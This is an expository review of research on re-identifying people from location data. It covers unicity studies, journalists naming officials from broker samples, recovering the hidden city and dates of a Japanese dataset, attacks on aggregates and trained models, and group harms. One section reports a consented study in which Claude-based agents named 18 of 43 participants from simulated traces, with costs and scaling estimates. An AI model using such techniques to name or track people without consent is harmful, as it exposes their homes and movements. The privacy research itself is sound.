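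Some people are much easier to single out than others. In *There goes Wally*, traces that three points always singled out covered about 550 square kilometres and 17 locations on average, while those that three points almost never singled out covered 86 square kilometres and between five and six locations. Points from working hours were more identifying than points from night-time, when most people are at home, and points in rarely visited places were more identifying than points in busy ones. In a 2015 study by de Montjoye and colleagues of credit-card records from 1.1 million people, four purchases singled out 90 per cent of them. Women were 1.2 times as easy to single out as men, and people with high incomes 1.7 times as easy as people with low ones, perhaps because they used a wider variety of shops.

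### Being unique and being named

Farzanehfar and colleagues compare their 22 per cent minimum with the 5 per cent risk of re-identification (putting a name to a record) that a United Nations humanitarian data centre considers acceptable. They therefore treat unicity as the chance of being named, an assumption that critics dispute.

Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015) criticized the credit-card study because they worried that alarming headlines would stop public bodies from releasing data that medical and social researchers need. They pointed out that a unique record has no name attached until someone links it to an outside source that has one. The card data covered only part of a country's population, so someone missing from the data could also match the record. They also doubted that an attacker would often know the shop, date and approximate price of several small purchases.

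These points are correct, but how much they matter depends on who the attacker is. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017), a reply to the same line of criticism, concedes that a unique match in a sample can be a coincidence. But if the attacker knows that the target is in the data, the match has to be right. An employer who issued Ana's phone, for example, knows which carrier she uses. A coincidence also becomes unlikely if three known points lead to one trace and two more known points fit it. Locations are also easier to learn than shopping receipts. Farzanehfar and colleagues mention geotagged posts, online check-ins and seeing someone make a call.

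Sánchez and colleagues' objection is stronger against bulk identification, where a stranger tries to match thousands of people at once. In *De-anonymization of Mobility Trajectories*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of matching on a week of phone records from 2.16 million people in Shanghai and locations that 56,683 of them had sent to the social network Weibo. They knew the true pairings. Five points from the phone records singled out more than 75 per cent of people, but the best of seven published matching methods scored only about 20 per cent on a measure that gives partial credit when the right trace ranks near the top.

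Unicity studies usually take the known points from the dataset itself, so they match perfectly, unlike real outside information. More than a third of the Weibo records were over two kilometres from the same person's location in the phone network's data, and only 30 per cent fell in the same hour as a phone record from the same area. Each person also supplied only about four Weibo records over the week. Wang and colleagues' methods, which allow for such errors, reached about 40 per cent at best.

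The test was easier than real life because everyone in the Weibo data was also in the phone data, but harder because it lasted only a week. Kondor, Hashemian and colleagues (2017), in *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets*, estimated how the chance of a correct match changes with time, using phone and transport card records from millions of people in Singapore. For regular travellers, they expected correct matches for 16.8 per cent after one week and more than 55 per cent after four. They had no true pairings to check against, so these figures are estimates rather than measured success rates.

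Unicity can also understate the privacy risk. If two people's traces both contain every point an observer knows, and both include the same clinic, the observer learns that the person visited the clinic without knowing which trace is theirs. *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* describes how Sui and colleagues looked for this in the Wi-Fi logs of 150,000 people at Tsinghua University. Three random points failed to single out 35 per cent of the traces. In 40 per cent of those cases, all the matching traces had the same two most-visited places, so the points still revealed where the person spent most time.

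## Attempts to put names to location traces

Researchers and journalists have tried to put names to the location traces of real people, using sources such as phone directories and company websites. The first measured attempt, in 2007, identified about one person in twenty. A 2026 study using AI agents identified 18 of 43 people.

### Krumm's drivers

Krumm lent GPS receivers to fellow Microsoft employees and their adult relatives for *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks* (2007), and they drove with the receivers for at least two weeks. He removed the names from 172 drivers' traces, used software to estimate where each driver lived from the car's movements, and then searched a free online phone directory for a name at that location.

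The best of four methods for finding drivers' homes was within 61 metres half the time. The directory search then produced the right name for at most nine drivers, or 5 per cent. A separate address lookup, without the directory, found the right home address for 22 drivers, or 13 per cent.

The directory explains much of the low score. When Krumm searched it for the drivers' real addresses, it listed only a third of the drivers under their own names. The rest had unlisted addresses, lived in blocks of flats or had addresses listed under somebody else's name, perhaps a previous occupant's. So Krumm could have identified at most 57 of the 172 drivers this way, and the nine he did identify are about 16 per cent of those. The address software also performed poorly, matching only 1.2 per cent of the recorded time to the drivers' own addresses, although they must have spent far more of it at home.

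Krumm also pointed out that an attacker with a list of names might not know which few were correct, and a stranger could do little with such a list.

Krumm then measured how much the data would have to be altered to protect everyone's address. Deleting the points around each home worked only when the deleted circle had a radius of two kilometres. Rounding every point to a five-kilometre grid also worked, but it would ruin the data for most purposes, because nobody could tell which road a car was on. Deleting points near homes does less damage to a traffic survey, which needs little data from residential streets.

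### Journalists and broker data

Krumm's volunteers knew that they were in a study. Journalists have since tried the same thing with records that companies collected for sale.

*Twelve Million Phones, One Dataset, Zero Privacy* (Thompson and Warzel, 2019), published in the New York Times, examined a file of more than 50 billion location points from over 12 million American phones, recorded over several months in 2016 and 2017. People who were not authorized to share the file leaked it to the reporters. The reporters concentrated on people in positions of power and identified scores of them with the help of public information such as home addresses. In most cases a home and an office were enough to identify someone, as Golle and Partridge's figures suggest.

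Once Thompson and Warzel had a name, they could follow that person's movements through the rest of the trace. They followed a senior Defense Department official through the Women's March of January 2017 and home to Virginia, and found that his wife had been at the march too. They saw a Microsoft engineer visit Amazon's campus one Tuesday afternoon and start a job at Amazon the next month. The engineer confirmed that the visit was for an interview and agreed to be named.

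Later investigators did not need leaked data, because brokers give away samples to attract customers. In *Targeting the EU* (2025), the German news site netzpolitik.org and four other news organisations analysed two free samples with about 278 million location records from Belgium. They found 264 devices in the European Commission's headquarters and 756 in the European Parliament. They also worked out the home addresses of five people who worked or had worked for the EU, three of them in senior posts. Two of the five confirmed that the data showed their home, workplace and movements. A reporter at L'Echo, one of the Belgian partners, found a colleague's movements in a free sample that covered only two weeks, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026).

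Irish reporters posed as the founders of a new analytics firm and received two weeks of movements from 64,000 phones, again for free. RTÉ's *Security concern as tens of thousands of phone locations for sale* (2025) reports that they identified a member of a politician's staff, who confirmed the data were accurate. The reporters could also follow phones from naval and army bases to houses, but chose not to find out whose phones they were. The Irish privacy regulator then persuaded a broker to suspend, for at least 28 days, its services that used Irish users' location data, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Further Update from the DPC regarding RTÉ's Prime Time Investigation* (2025).

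These investigations show that an outsider can name people in ordinary commercial data without access to police databases. They don't show how often attempts succeed, because the reporters looked for people at prominent addresses, who are easier to find than most, and published their successes without counting their failures. Some phones also appear too rarely in the data for anyone to name their owners. A digital rights campaigner gave the *Targeting the EU* team her advertising identifier, and they found only one location point for her in the whole dataset.

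### Hiding the city and the date

Organisations that release mobility data for research can try to prevent this kind of linking by hiding where and when people moved. In 2024 a research team published YJMob100K, which contains 75 days of movements by 100,000 people in Japan. Each record gives a square on a 200-by-200 grid and a half-hour slot on a numbered day. The team withheld the name of the city and the date of day 0, so someone who knows that a colleague was at a certain hospital on a certain morning can't look up that visit in the data.

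In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, a French team recovered both the place and the date. To find the city, they compared the density of people on the grid with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, allowing for the possibility that the publishers had flipped or rotated the grid. Nagoya was by far the best match. Another researcher had already pointed to Nagoya, but the French team also matched each grid square to its real location. They describe the result as accurate to the metre, but this can only apply to the grid's position, since each record still covers a square 500 metres wide.

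The team inferred the dates from holidays. Activity in residential areas followed one pattern on working days and another on days off, and five days off fell outside weekends, one of them on a Tuesday. The team searched the Japanese calendar from 2015 to 2024 and found only one period that matched all five. It began on 15 September 2019 and included a Tuesday holiday for the new emperor's enthronement.

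Other events support that date. Activity collapsed on day 27, which would be 12 October 2019, when Typhoon Hagibis struck Japan. Crowds at a Nagoya exhibition centre rose on the dates of six public events, and the largest peak matched a motor show with about 206,000 visitors.

Once real places and dates are restored, outside knowledge can again be used to identify someone. One known point singled out about 13 per cent of the people in the data, compared with 97 per cent for two. Home and work squares alone were unique for 68 per cent, and adding the most visited other place raised this to 91 per cent. These figures overstate the risk somewhat, because the 100,000 people are only a sample of the area's population.

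The team also looked at squares that contain sensitive places such as clinics, mosques and party offices. Among people who had been in such squares, the three squares they visited most were enough to single out more than half. These people may not have visited the sensitive place itself, because a 500-metre square in a city also contains shops, flats and bus stops.

The researchers stopped there and named nobody, for ethical reasons. They told the dataset's publishers and privacy regulators, including Japan's, what they had found.

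They then tested whether three stronger methods of protection would have worked. The first moved every point by a random distance in a random direction, with a privacy setting that corresponds to a radius of one kilometre. Nagoya was still the best match, and the errors in people's estimated homes grew only modestly. Someone who sleeps at home every night leaves many shifted copies of the same point, whose errors tend to cancel out.

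The second method, randomised response, keeps a record's true square with probability p and otherwise replaces it with one of the other squares at random:

p = e^ε ÷ (e^ε + k − 1)

Here k is the number of squares and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values hiding more. If all 40,000 squares are possible answers and ε is 6, then p is about 1 per cent, so 99 records in 100 are false. Repeated records can still reveal a person's home, however. Suppose Ana has 500 night-time records at home. About five stay correct, while the other 495 scatter over 40,000 squares and hardly ever land in the same one more than twice, so her home still stands out. At ε = 2, only about one record in 5,400 stays correct, and her home no longer stands out.

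When ε was 2 or less, the team could seldom recover people's homes and workplaces, but estimates of how many people were in each part of the city became badly wrong. When ε was 6 or more, the estimates were good, but homes and workplaces were nearly as exposed as before.

The third method scrambled the grid squares separately for each person. This made estimates of home and work far worse, but it also made the data far less useful for planning. The team reports that Nagoya was still the most likely city, which is odd because separate scrambling should flatten the density map.

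None of the three methods kept the data both private and useful. But all three alter individual traces, so the test can't support the team's broader conclusion that current techniques are insufficient. The team left out a more complex method that works on whole trajectories, because it would take too much computing at this scale, and did not test artificial traces.

### Removing the codes

A holder can also remove the codes, so that nothing shows which trips belong to the same person. Some cycling and transport projects do this. A stranger who recognises one of Ana's trips then learns only about that trip, unless the trips can be linked again.

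Ströbl and Kapp (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, removed the user codes from GPS trips and tried to work out which trips belonged to the same person. They used 1,186 trips by 74 people in Berlin, mostly students, and 5,101 trips by 73 people in Beijing, many of them Microsoft employees. They grouped trips that looked like the same person's routine, and used the true codes only to check the result. They then assumed that an attacker knew four random points from one person's trips, and measured how many of that person's other trips the groups would reveal.

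Two numbers matter here. Precision is the share of the trips assigned to a person that really are theirs, and recall is the share of their real trips that the attacker finds. If the method gives Ana eight trips, of which six are hers, and misses a seventh, precision is 6/8 and recall is 6/7. The F-score combines them:

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For Ana this is 0.80. The median person scored 0.72 in Berlin and 0.28 in Beijing.

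Exposure varied widely around the medians. For the most exposed quarter of people in Berlin, the method would typically find 18 of a person's 21 trips, along with one wrong trip. For the most exposed quarter in Beijing, it would find 75 of 113, along with 22 wrong ones. People who often went to places that few others visited tended to be more exposed, at least in Beijing, while the number of trips they had contributed made no clear difference.

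Fitness and cycling apps often let users hide their homes by cutting off the start and end of each trip. When Ströbl and Kapp cut between 100 and 300 metres from both ends, the median score fell by 0.15 in Berlin but rose slightly in Beijing, so this protection is unreliable.

The method would probably do worse on a large dataset. It depends on finding squares where only one person's trips begin or end around a given time, and these are much easier to find among 74 people than among 74,000. Ströbl and Kapp suggest that the trips of a more varied group than students or Microsoft staff would overlap less, leaving people more exposed, but they had no larger dataset to test this on. They linked trips to an unnamed person and did not try to name anyone.

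### AI agents

Krumm's method could not identify anyone missing from the one directory it searched. A person doing the same job would have gone on to check other sources, such as a company website or a news article, and ruled out names that didn't fit. That takes hours of skilled work, which has limited how many people anyone could identify this way.

Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested whether AI agents could put names to location traces. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as web search, and decide its next step from what it finds. The researchers recruited 43 people in Switzerland who gave their names and their home and work addresses and consented to attempts to identify them.

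For each participant, the researchers simulated three weeks of phone locations around the person's real home and, if they had one, real workplace. They added random errors, gaps and invented leisure stops to make the data resemble a real broker dataset, which they had examined without identifying anyone in it.

The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, and had access only to a trace and the public web. It estimated where the phone's owner lived and worked, searched for people publicly connected with those places, and looked for independent evidence that the most likely candidate was the owner. It stopped without giving a name if the evidence at any stage was too weak. It contacted nobody and used no fake accounts. The researchers adjusted it on six separate traces before the test and changed nothing once the test began.

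Some people can't be identified from public sources, so the researchers, who knew the answers, first searched the web themselves to see who could be. They judged that public information could lead to one named person in 25 cases, to a household in two, and to neither in 16.

| What public sources allowed | Agents named one person | Agents found a household | Agents gave no result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
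| One named person | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| A household | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |

The agents named 18 of the 25 identifiable people (72 per cent), or 42 per cent of all 43 people. Most of the failures were near misses. In two cases they found only the correct household, which gave them at least the surname. In two of the five cases without a result, they found the right name but rejected it for lack of evidence.

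They gave 19 names, and 18 were correct. This is the study's most important result because it removes the difficulty that Krumm described. Someone with such a list can act on it without checking each name. But the numbers are small, so the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide. They run from about 75 to 99 per cent for the share of names that were correct, and from about 28 to 57 per cent for the share of all participants named.

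Thees and colleagues compare their 72 per cent with Krumm's 5 per cent, but their figure is a share of only the identifiable people, while Krumm's is a share of everyone. Measured on the same basis, the improvement is smaller, though still large.

| | Krumm's drivers | Swiss participants |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable from the public sources used | 33% | 58% |
| Named, as a share of those identifiable | 16% | 72% |
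| Named, as a share of everyone | 5% | 42% |

Both factors grew. Agents can search the whole web, so they can reach more people, and they succeed far more often with the people they can reach. Some of the difference comes from the data. Krumm used real recordings from cars, which people sometimes park away from home, whereas the Swiss traces were designed to have their densest clusters at the correct addresses.

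Real broker data could be harder to work with, because they contain larger errors and some phones appear only once. The simulated people were at home in the evening and at work during the day, so the test doesn't show how the agents would handle a nurse on night shifts. Real data could also be easier, because they record genuine leisure visits, such as a weekly match at a sports club, that could help to confirm a name.

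The participants were also a convenience sample from one country. Thirty-two of them had a LinkedIn profile, 33 were named on a company website and 19 were listed in a public residential register. Those in the register were easier to identify. Switzerland also has a national register of buildings, which the system used to check whether an address was a single household. In a country without one, the system would have to rely on rougher information. A population with fewer office workers would probably be less visible online.

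Each attempt cost an average of $2.24 in model fees and took 17 minutes without supervision. The 43 attempts cost about $96 in total, or a little over $5 per correct name. At $2.24 per attempt, running the system on all 64,000 phones in RTÉ's free sample would cost about $143,000, a small sum for a government or a large company. A hundred agents working at once would take about eight days. The share of correct names would probably fall, because many phones in such a sample have too few points and the websites that the agents rely on limit automated searches.

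The low cost doesn't by itself show that agents beat people, because Thees and colleagues did not time a human analyst on the same traces. Their web searches aren't a fair comparison, since they already knew whom they were looking for. They also didn't test a simpler automated system, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the language model and how much from better online directories. They ran each case only once, so it is also unclear how often a second attempt would give a different answer.

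The effort needed to name people still matters, because many arguments for releasing pseudonymised data assume that naming them is possible but too laborious to be worthwhile. Thees and colleagues argue that agents undermine both this assumption and the claim that such data fall outside European privacy law, whose scope depends on whether identification is reasonably likely.

To prevent misuse, Thees and colleagues published neither the prompts nor the code, and they withheld the simulated traces because these point to the participants' real homes. Other researchers therefore can't repeat the experiment exactly. The result also depends on which requests a given model refuses, and a company can change that from one version to the next. Thees and colleagues expect that people will be able to run parts of such a system on their own computers with freely downloadable models, where no company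 could notice or block the requests, but they haven't tested this.

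## Tests of aggregation, added noise and synthetic data as protection

The AI agents that Thees and colleagues tested needed a trace to work from. Instead of releasing its traces, a company can publish only counts, add random noise to those counts, release synthetic traces, or share a trained model. Researchers have tested all four methods, some much more carefully than others.

### Differential privacy

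Counts expose people when they are small, as with the hospital's count of one at 13:00. Random noise can hide such cases, and differential privacy is a way of working out how much noise is enough. A publishing method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of results S,

Pr(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) is in S)

One person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. For a count, the noise is usually drawn from a Laplace distribution centered at zero, with a scale of 1/ε if one record can change the count by one.

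If ε (epsilon) is 1, the noise stays within 3 of zero 95 per cent of the time. If 12 people visited a clinic, the published figure will usually be between 9 and 15, and a reader can't tell whether Ana was one of the 12. If 12,000 people passed through the main station, the figure will usually be between 11,997 and 12,003. The noise is the same size in both places, so it hides Ana equally well. But it can change the clinic's count by a quarter, while a transport planner will hardly notice it at the station.

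Epsilon limits how much a reader can learn about Ana. If ε is 1, someone who thinks it equally likely that she did or didn't visit the clinic can be at most 73 per cent sure after seeing the figure, because e ÷ (e + 1) is 0.73. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 52 per cent, but the clinic's figure could then be anything from 0 to 42. If ε is 5, the limit is 99 per cent, which gives her very little protection.

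All this depends on what counts as one record, which can be a single visit, everything one person does in a day, or the person's whole trace. Suppose Ana makes 20 recorded visits in a day and the holder protects each visit with an ε of 1. The noise hides any one visit. But she raises all 20 counts by one, while the noise raises some and lowers others, so an observer who knows where she went can combine the evidence. Her epsilons add up to 20 for the whole day, and e^20 is about 485 million.

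To give her an ε of 1 for the whole day, the holder must make the noise 20 times as wide. For a month with up to 600 visits, the noise must be 600 times as wide.

| What an ε of 1 protects | Usual published figure for 12 | Usual published figure for 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One visit | 9 to 15 | 11,997 to 12,003 |
| One person's day (up to 20 visits) | 0 to 72 | 11,940 to 12,060 |
| One person's month (up to 600 visits) | 0 to about 1,800 | about 10,200 to 13,800 |

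The holder can avoid much of this noise by publishing less. If each person is counted only once, in a single monthly total, noise of about 3 protects the whole trace. Noise also does less damage to counts than to individual traces, which is one reason the French team found no good setting when it altered traces in the Japanese data.

### Rebuilding paths from counts

Many data holders publish counts with no added noise. In *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, Xu, Tu and colleagues (2017) tested whether such counts hide individual paths. They used a week of records from 100,000 customers of a Chinese mobile operator and two weeks from 15,500 users of an app. They reduced both to the number of people at each mast in each half-hour, then had a program rebuild the paths. The program had no prior information about any individual and relied on general habits, such as staying in one place at night and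 repeating routines from day to day.

The reconstruction method placed 73 per cent of the points correctly for the operator's customers and 91 per cent for the app's users. The two most-visited places uniquely identified over 95 per cent of the rebuilt paths, so someone who knew a person's home and workplace could often have picked out that person's path.

These scores overstate how well the program worked. App users spent about 76 per cent of the time at their most-visited mast, so a program that placed everyone at home for the whole fortnight would have scored nearly as high. The operator's customers spent only 36 per cent of the time at theirs, which makes the program's 73 per cent more impressive. But those customers averaged 261 records over 336 half-hours, and Xu and colleagues filled the gaps by assuming steady movement between known points. At least a fifth of the locations treated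 as true were therefore estimates, based on much the same assumption that the program used for daytime travel.

When Xu and colleagues varied the size of the crowd, accuracy fell from 99 per cent for 1,000 people to about 50 per cent for 100,000. The second figure conflicts with their main result, which was also for 100,000 people. Their data also contained the same people in every half-hour, whereas real phones run out of battery and leave the city. The experiment is good evidence that exact counts expose small, stable groups, but weaker evidence about whole cities.

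### Detecting whether someone is in the counts

Membership inference is an easier task. It means working out whether a given person's data went into a published statistic or a trained model. This does the most harm when everyone in the data shares something private. If a set of counts covers only the movements of Alzheimer's patients, anyone who works out that Ana's data was included learns her diagnosis.

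Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017), in *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, ran the first such tests on location counts. They used four weeks of journeys by the 10,000 busiest London travel cards and three weeks of movements by 534 San Francisco taxis. For each target, they produced counts for many groups, half of which included the target, and trained a classifier to detect whether the target was in a group. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random group with the target above a random group without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

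The attacker needed a lot of information. In one version, the attacker had the real traces of 1,100 card holders, including the target. In another, the attacker had the counts for the same groups from earlier weeks and knew which groups had included the target.

*A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Guépin and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that doesn't need such data, which companies could reasonably say hardly anyone has. The attacker has only the published counts and some of the target's own visits. It uses the counts to generate artificial traces, with a version of the model that Farzanehfar and colleagues built to estimate unicity, and trains on those traces. The researchers tested the attack on a month of phone records from about 11,000 people in a Latin American city and a week of geotagged tweets from 4,840 people in Milan.

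| Study | Group size | What the attacker knew | Protection | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrgelis and colleagues | 100 | Traces of 1,100 card holders | None | 0.83 |
| Pyrgelis and colleagues | 1,000 | Traces of 1,100 card holders | None | About 0.6 |
| Pyrgelis and colleagues | 9,500 | Earlier counts for the same groups | None | 0.99 |
| Guan and colleagues | 1,000 | The target's visits | None | At least 0.99 |
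| Guan and colleagues | 1,000 | The target's visits | Noise, ε = 1 per visit | At least 0.9 |
| Guan and colleagues | 1,000 | A tenth of the target's visits | The same noise, with counts of one hidden | 0.84 (phone records) |
| Guan and colleagues | 1,000 | The target's visits | Noise, ε of 1 or less per person per day | Below 0.55 |

The result for 9,500 people is less alarming than it looks, because the attacker could succeed by recognising a group it had already seen. Taxis, which have less regular routines than commuters, were much harder to detect. The jump from about 0.6 to 0.99 for groups of 1,000 probably arose because Pyrgelis and colleagues reduced each station's counts to seven summary statistics, while Guan and colleagues used every hourly count. With hourly counts, a single zero at a place and hour where the target was present proves that the target isn't in the data.

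Guan and colleagues found that hiding every count of five or less worked as protection, lowering the AUC to below 0.55, but it also removed 99 per cent of the non-zero counts.

Guan and colleagues' results for noise show why an epsilon (ε) means little without its unit. With up to 20 visits a day, an ε of 10 per person per day gives noise with a width of 20/10, or 2. An ε of 0.5 per visit gives 1/0.5, which is also 2. The attack scored at least 0.9 on the phone records in both cases. They point out that companies use settings in this range. Apple, for example, has used an ε between 2 and 16 per person per day when collecting some iPhone data. They didn't test noise that protects a whole trace, which should protect people better.

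In these tests the target was in half the groups, which is better odds than real attackers usually have. If an attacker tested everyone in a city where few people are in the data, even an accurate attack would mostly flag people who are not in it, just as MoveGPT's test for abnormal traces would mostly flag normal ones. The attack is more dangerous when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that a particular person is in the data. The attacker also needs to know when that person visited each place, because Guan and colleagues found the attack much less effective with the places alone.

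### Leakage from trained models

A company that deletes its location traces and keeps only the model may still hold personal data. In *Where Have You Been?*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked three kinds of model that predict a user's next place. They trained the models on New York check-ins by 1,070 users of Foursquare and 1,419 users of Gowalla, two location-sharing apps. The attacker could query a model about a user and see the model's score for every place.

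The models had learned some people's habits too well. In a trial with ten users and random starting places, the model predicted the user's most-visited place 32.5 per cent of the time, although that place made up only 18.7 per cent of the user's records. This attack depends on the model accepting a user's identity as an input. MoveGPT doesn't, so nobody could directly ask it where a particular person usually goes.

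It is harder to tell whether a model has memorised one person's trace or only learned common patterns. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) compared the probability a model gave each training trace with the probabilities it gave similarly shaped traces from outside the training data. If the model had memorised nothing, about 10 per cent of the training traces should rank in the top tenth of their comparison groups by probability. For one simple neural network, the figure was 22 per cent on phone records from Shanghai, 67 per cent on records from Shenzhen and 89 per cent on the Japanese dataset YJMob100K.

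Some of this preference may be harmless. Kouam and colleagues trained each model on only 2,000 three-day traces, which probably missed many of the 30,785 squares in the Japanese data. A model would give low probabilities to comparison traces that crossed those squares even if it had stored nothing personal. Their simulated attacks provide stronger evidence. An attacker who knew part of a trace tried to get the model to complete it, and needed fewer attempts the more strongly the model favoured that trace.

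In Shenzhen, the models most strongly memorised the movements of people with regular, local routines. Unicity studies found roughly the same people hardest to single out, so such routines may protect people in a dataset but expose them in a model.

Developers can make a model differentially private by adding noise during training. When Cai and colleagues did this with an ε of 5, the model's top ten predictions included the correct place in only 5 per cent of cases, down from 71 per cent. Protecting only selected details, such as home addresses, reduced accuracy less, but no single defence stopped all their attacks without a substantial loss of accuracy.

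This evidence is thin because both studies used small models and little data, and neither tested a commercial product or a foundation model trained on hundreds of thousands of people. With more training data, each trace should affect a model less, but a larger model can also store more traces.

### Synthetic traces and shared models

Synthetic traces come from a model trained on real ones. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (*WorldMove, a global open data for human mobility*, 2026) released them for more than 1,600 cities in 179 countries. They trained the model on phone records from Shanghai, Nanchang and Senegal and card payments from New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. For every other city, it needs only public information, such as population maps and estimated commuting flows.

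To test privacy, Yuan and colleagues trained classifiers to tell real training traces from synthetic ones. The classifiers were right 50 to 60 per cent of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that the model hadn't memorised anyone. But this test measures how realistic the synthetic traces are, and the classifiers would be right about half the time even if the model had copied its training data exactly. A membership test would compare traces used in training with real traces left out of it.

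The risk probably falls mainly on people in the six places the traces came from, since residents of the other cities contributed none. One of the paper's ethics statements says the researchers processed no individual-level data, which is true of the public inputs but not of the phone and card records used to train the model.

Synthetic data can also follow one person's movements much more closely. In *Modeling Human Spatial Mobility Patterns with the Lévy Flight Cluster Model*, Wolff, Dobra and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to each of 293 devices separately and proposed using its output as anonymised data. The model learns the places each person keeps returning to, so Ana's synthetic data would still show her sleeping on Mill Road.

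MoveGCL, the method in *Breaking Data Silos*, uses synthetic traces to avoid pooling data. One holder trains a model on its city's data and passes the model on. The next holder uses it to generate traces for the first city, mixes them with its own real data and continues the training. This reduces accuracy only slightly. In Atlanta, the model's top prediction was correct 28.2 per cent of the time, compared with 28.8 per cent when the researchers pooled all the data.

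The researchers ran three privacy tests. In the first, more than 95 per cent of the invented traces matched no real trace on more than half their points. But the test scored any two traces of different lengths as completely different, so a copy with one extra stop would pass. In the second, classifiers correctly guessed whether a trace was in the training data about 50 per cent of the time. They used only how closely the model's output resembled a given trace, whereas anyone who later obtains the model can examine all of it.

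The third test estimated an epsilon for each of a sample of traces. *Breaking Data Silos* emphasises that about three quarters were around 2 or lower. Differential privacy has to hold for everyone, though, and the other quarter averaged far higher. In New York the median was 0.7, the 75th percentile was 2.0 and the mean was 3.4. The mean can be that high only if the top quarter averaged at least 10, and e^10 is about 22,000. The same calculation gives a top-quarter average of at least 7 in each of the other five cities.

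To generate synthetic traces for the first city, whoever receives the model next also needs data on where real traces there began, broken down by length. For an unusual length, this data could describe one person.

### Harm to groups

All these methods are designed to preserve crowd movements, because they make the data useful. Guan and colleagues observe that much of the value of location counts comes from showing where and when a population moves.

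Suppose 12,000 people in one district attend Friday prayers, and the data holder adds enough noise to protect each person's records for the whole month. The published figure will usually be between 10,200 and 13,800. Nobody can tell from it whether a particular person attended, but it is accurate enough for police who want to close the nearest station every Friday.

Differential privacy permits this by design. It guarantees that the figure would be nearly the same without Ana's data, so the station would close even if she withdrew it. The guarantee also weakens as a group grows, because the epsilons add up across people. Noise can therefore hide a gathering of 12 people but not one of 12,000. If 100 worshippers each have an ε of 1, their combined ε is 100, which gives them no useful protection as a group.

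Synthetic data and shared models also fail to protect people as a group. Yuan and colleagues judge their synthetic traces partly by how well they reproduce real commuting flows, so better synthetic data show more clearly when a district empties and where its people go. Google's model used only aggregated inputs and could still estimate which areas were poor. A stricter epsilon would not protect the people of such a district from someone who wanted to act against all of them; only limits on how the holder may use the forecast could do that.

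## Field experiments on changing where people go and what they do

To find out how a text message, a cheaper bus fare or a closed station would change people's travel, someone has to try it and compare the result with what would have happened otherwise. A forecast that 12,000 people will travel to Friday prayers doesn't show what would change their plans.

Randomised trials give the cleanest comparison. Researchers use a lottery to decide who gets the message and who goes into a control group, and then calculate

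effect = average outcome with the message − average outcome without it

Because people were assigned to groups at random, a large difference between the groups must come from the message. A natural experiment instead compares groups divided by circumstance, such as a border between two counties with different rules. This is weaker evidence because the groups may differ in other ways.

Without an experiment, records of ordinary behaviour can be misleading. Suppose a model learns that people who receive a shopping centre's discount alerts visit it twice as often as others. Keen shoppers are the ones who sign up for alerts, so sending alerts to everybody else might not increase visits, even though the model predicts visits well.

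### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Computer scientists use the term performative prediction for cases where publishing or acting on a forecast changes the thing it forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that this can make the prediction wrong or self-fulfilling. For example, a traffic app's warning of a jam on the ring road can turn out wrong because drivers respond by avoiding the road.

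*Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought it ruled out reliable economic forecasts altogether. In the 1950s three scholars, among them the economist Franco Modigliani, replied that a forecast can still come true after people react to it, provided that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Write g(f) for the number of people who come to a square after the city publishes a forecast of f. The forecast is right when

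g(f) = f

Suppose 6,000 people would come if the city published no forecast, and a forecast keeps one person away for every two it predicts, so a forecast of f brings g(f) = 6,000 − f/2 people. If the city forecasts 6,000, only 3,000 come, but a forecast of 4,000 is correct.

A correct forecast can be impossible if the reaction to it changes abruptly at some threshold. Suppose 6,000 people come when the station is open, but the police close it whenever the published forecast exceeds 5,000, which cuts the crowd to 1,000. Any forecast above 5,000 will then be too high, and any other forecast will be too low.

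Accurate predictions can also hide harm. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasters can always find predictions that shape outcomes and still match what happens on average, and warns that such predictions are not always desirable. A bus company might predict that nobody from a poor district will travel on Sundays, cancel the Sunday buses and turn out to be right. That forecast would get a perfect score on a benchmark. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes deploying a predictive model as a causal intervention.

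### A reminder to vote

One of the largest trials of steering people's behavior took place on Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, randomly assigned every adult American who opened the site that day to one of three groups. About 60 million saw a reminder to vote, with a link to find a polling place, an "I Voted" button and the faces of up to six friends who had pressed it. About 611,000 saw the same reminder without the faces, and 613,000 saw no reminder. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records, which show whether a person voted but not for whom.

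Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the trial in the 2012 presidential election, with 15 million matched users.

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in turnout (percentage points) | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 95% confidence interval | about 0.06 to 0.72 | 0.03 to 0.44 |
| Estimated extra votes from recipients | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Estimated extra votes from their close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |

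The 2010 estimate of 60,000 votes counts only people the researchers could match to voting records. An effect of 0.39 points on 6.3 million matched users gives about 25,000 votes, and the states with usable records had about 40 per cent of registered voters, so the national figure comes to about 61,000. This method assumes that the reminder had no effect on unmatched users. The same effect on all 60 million people would be about 234,000 votes.

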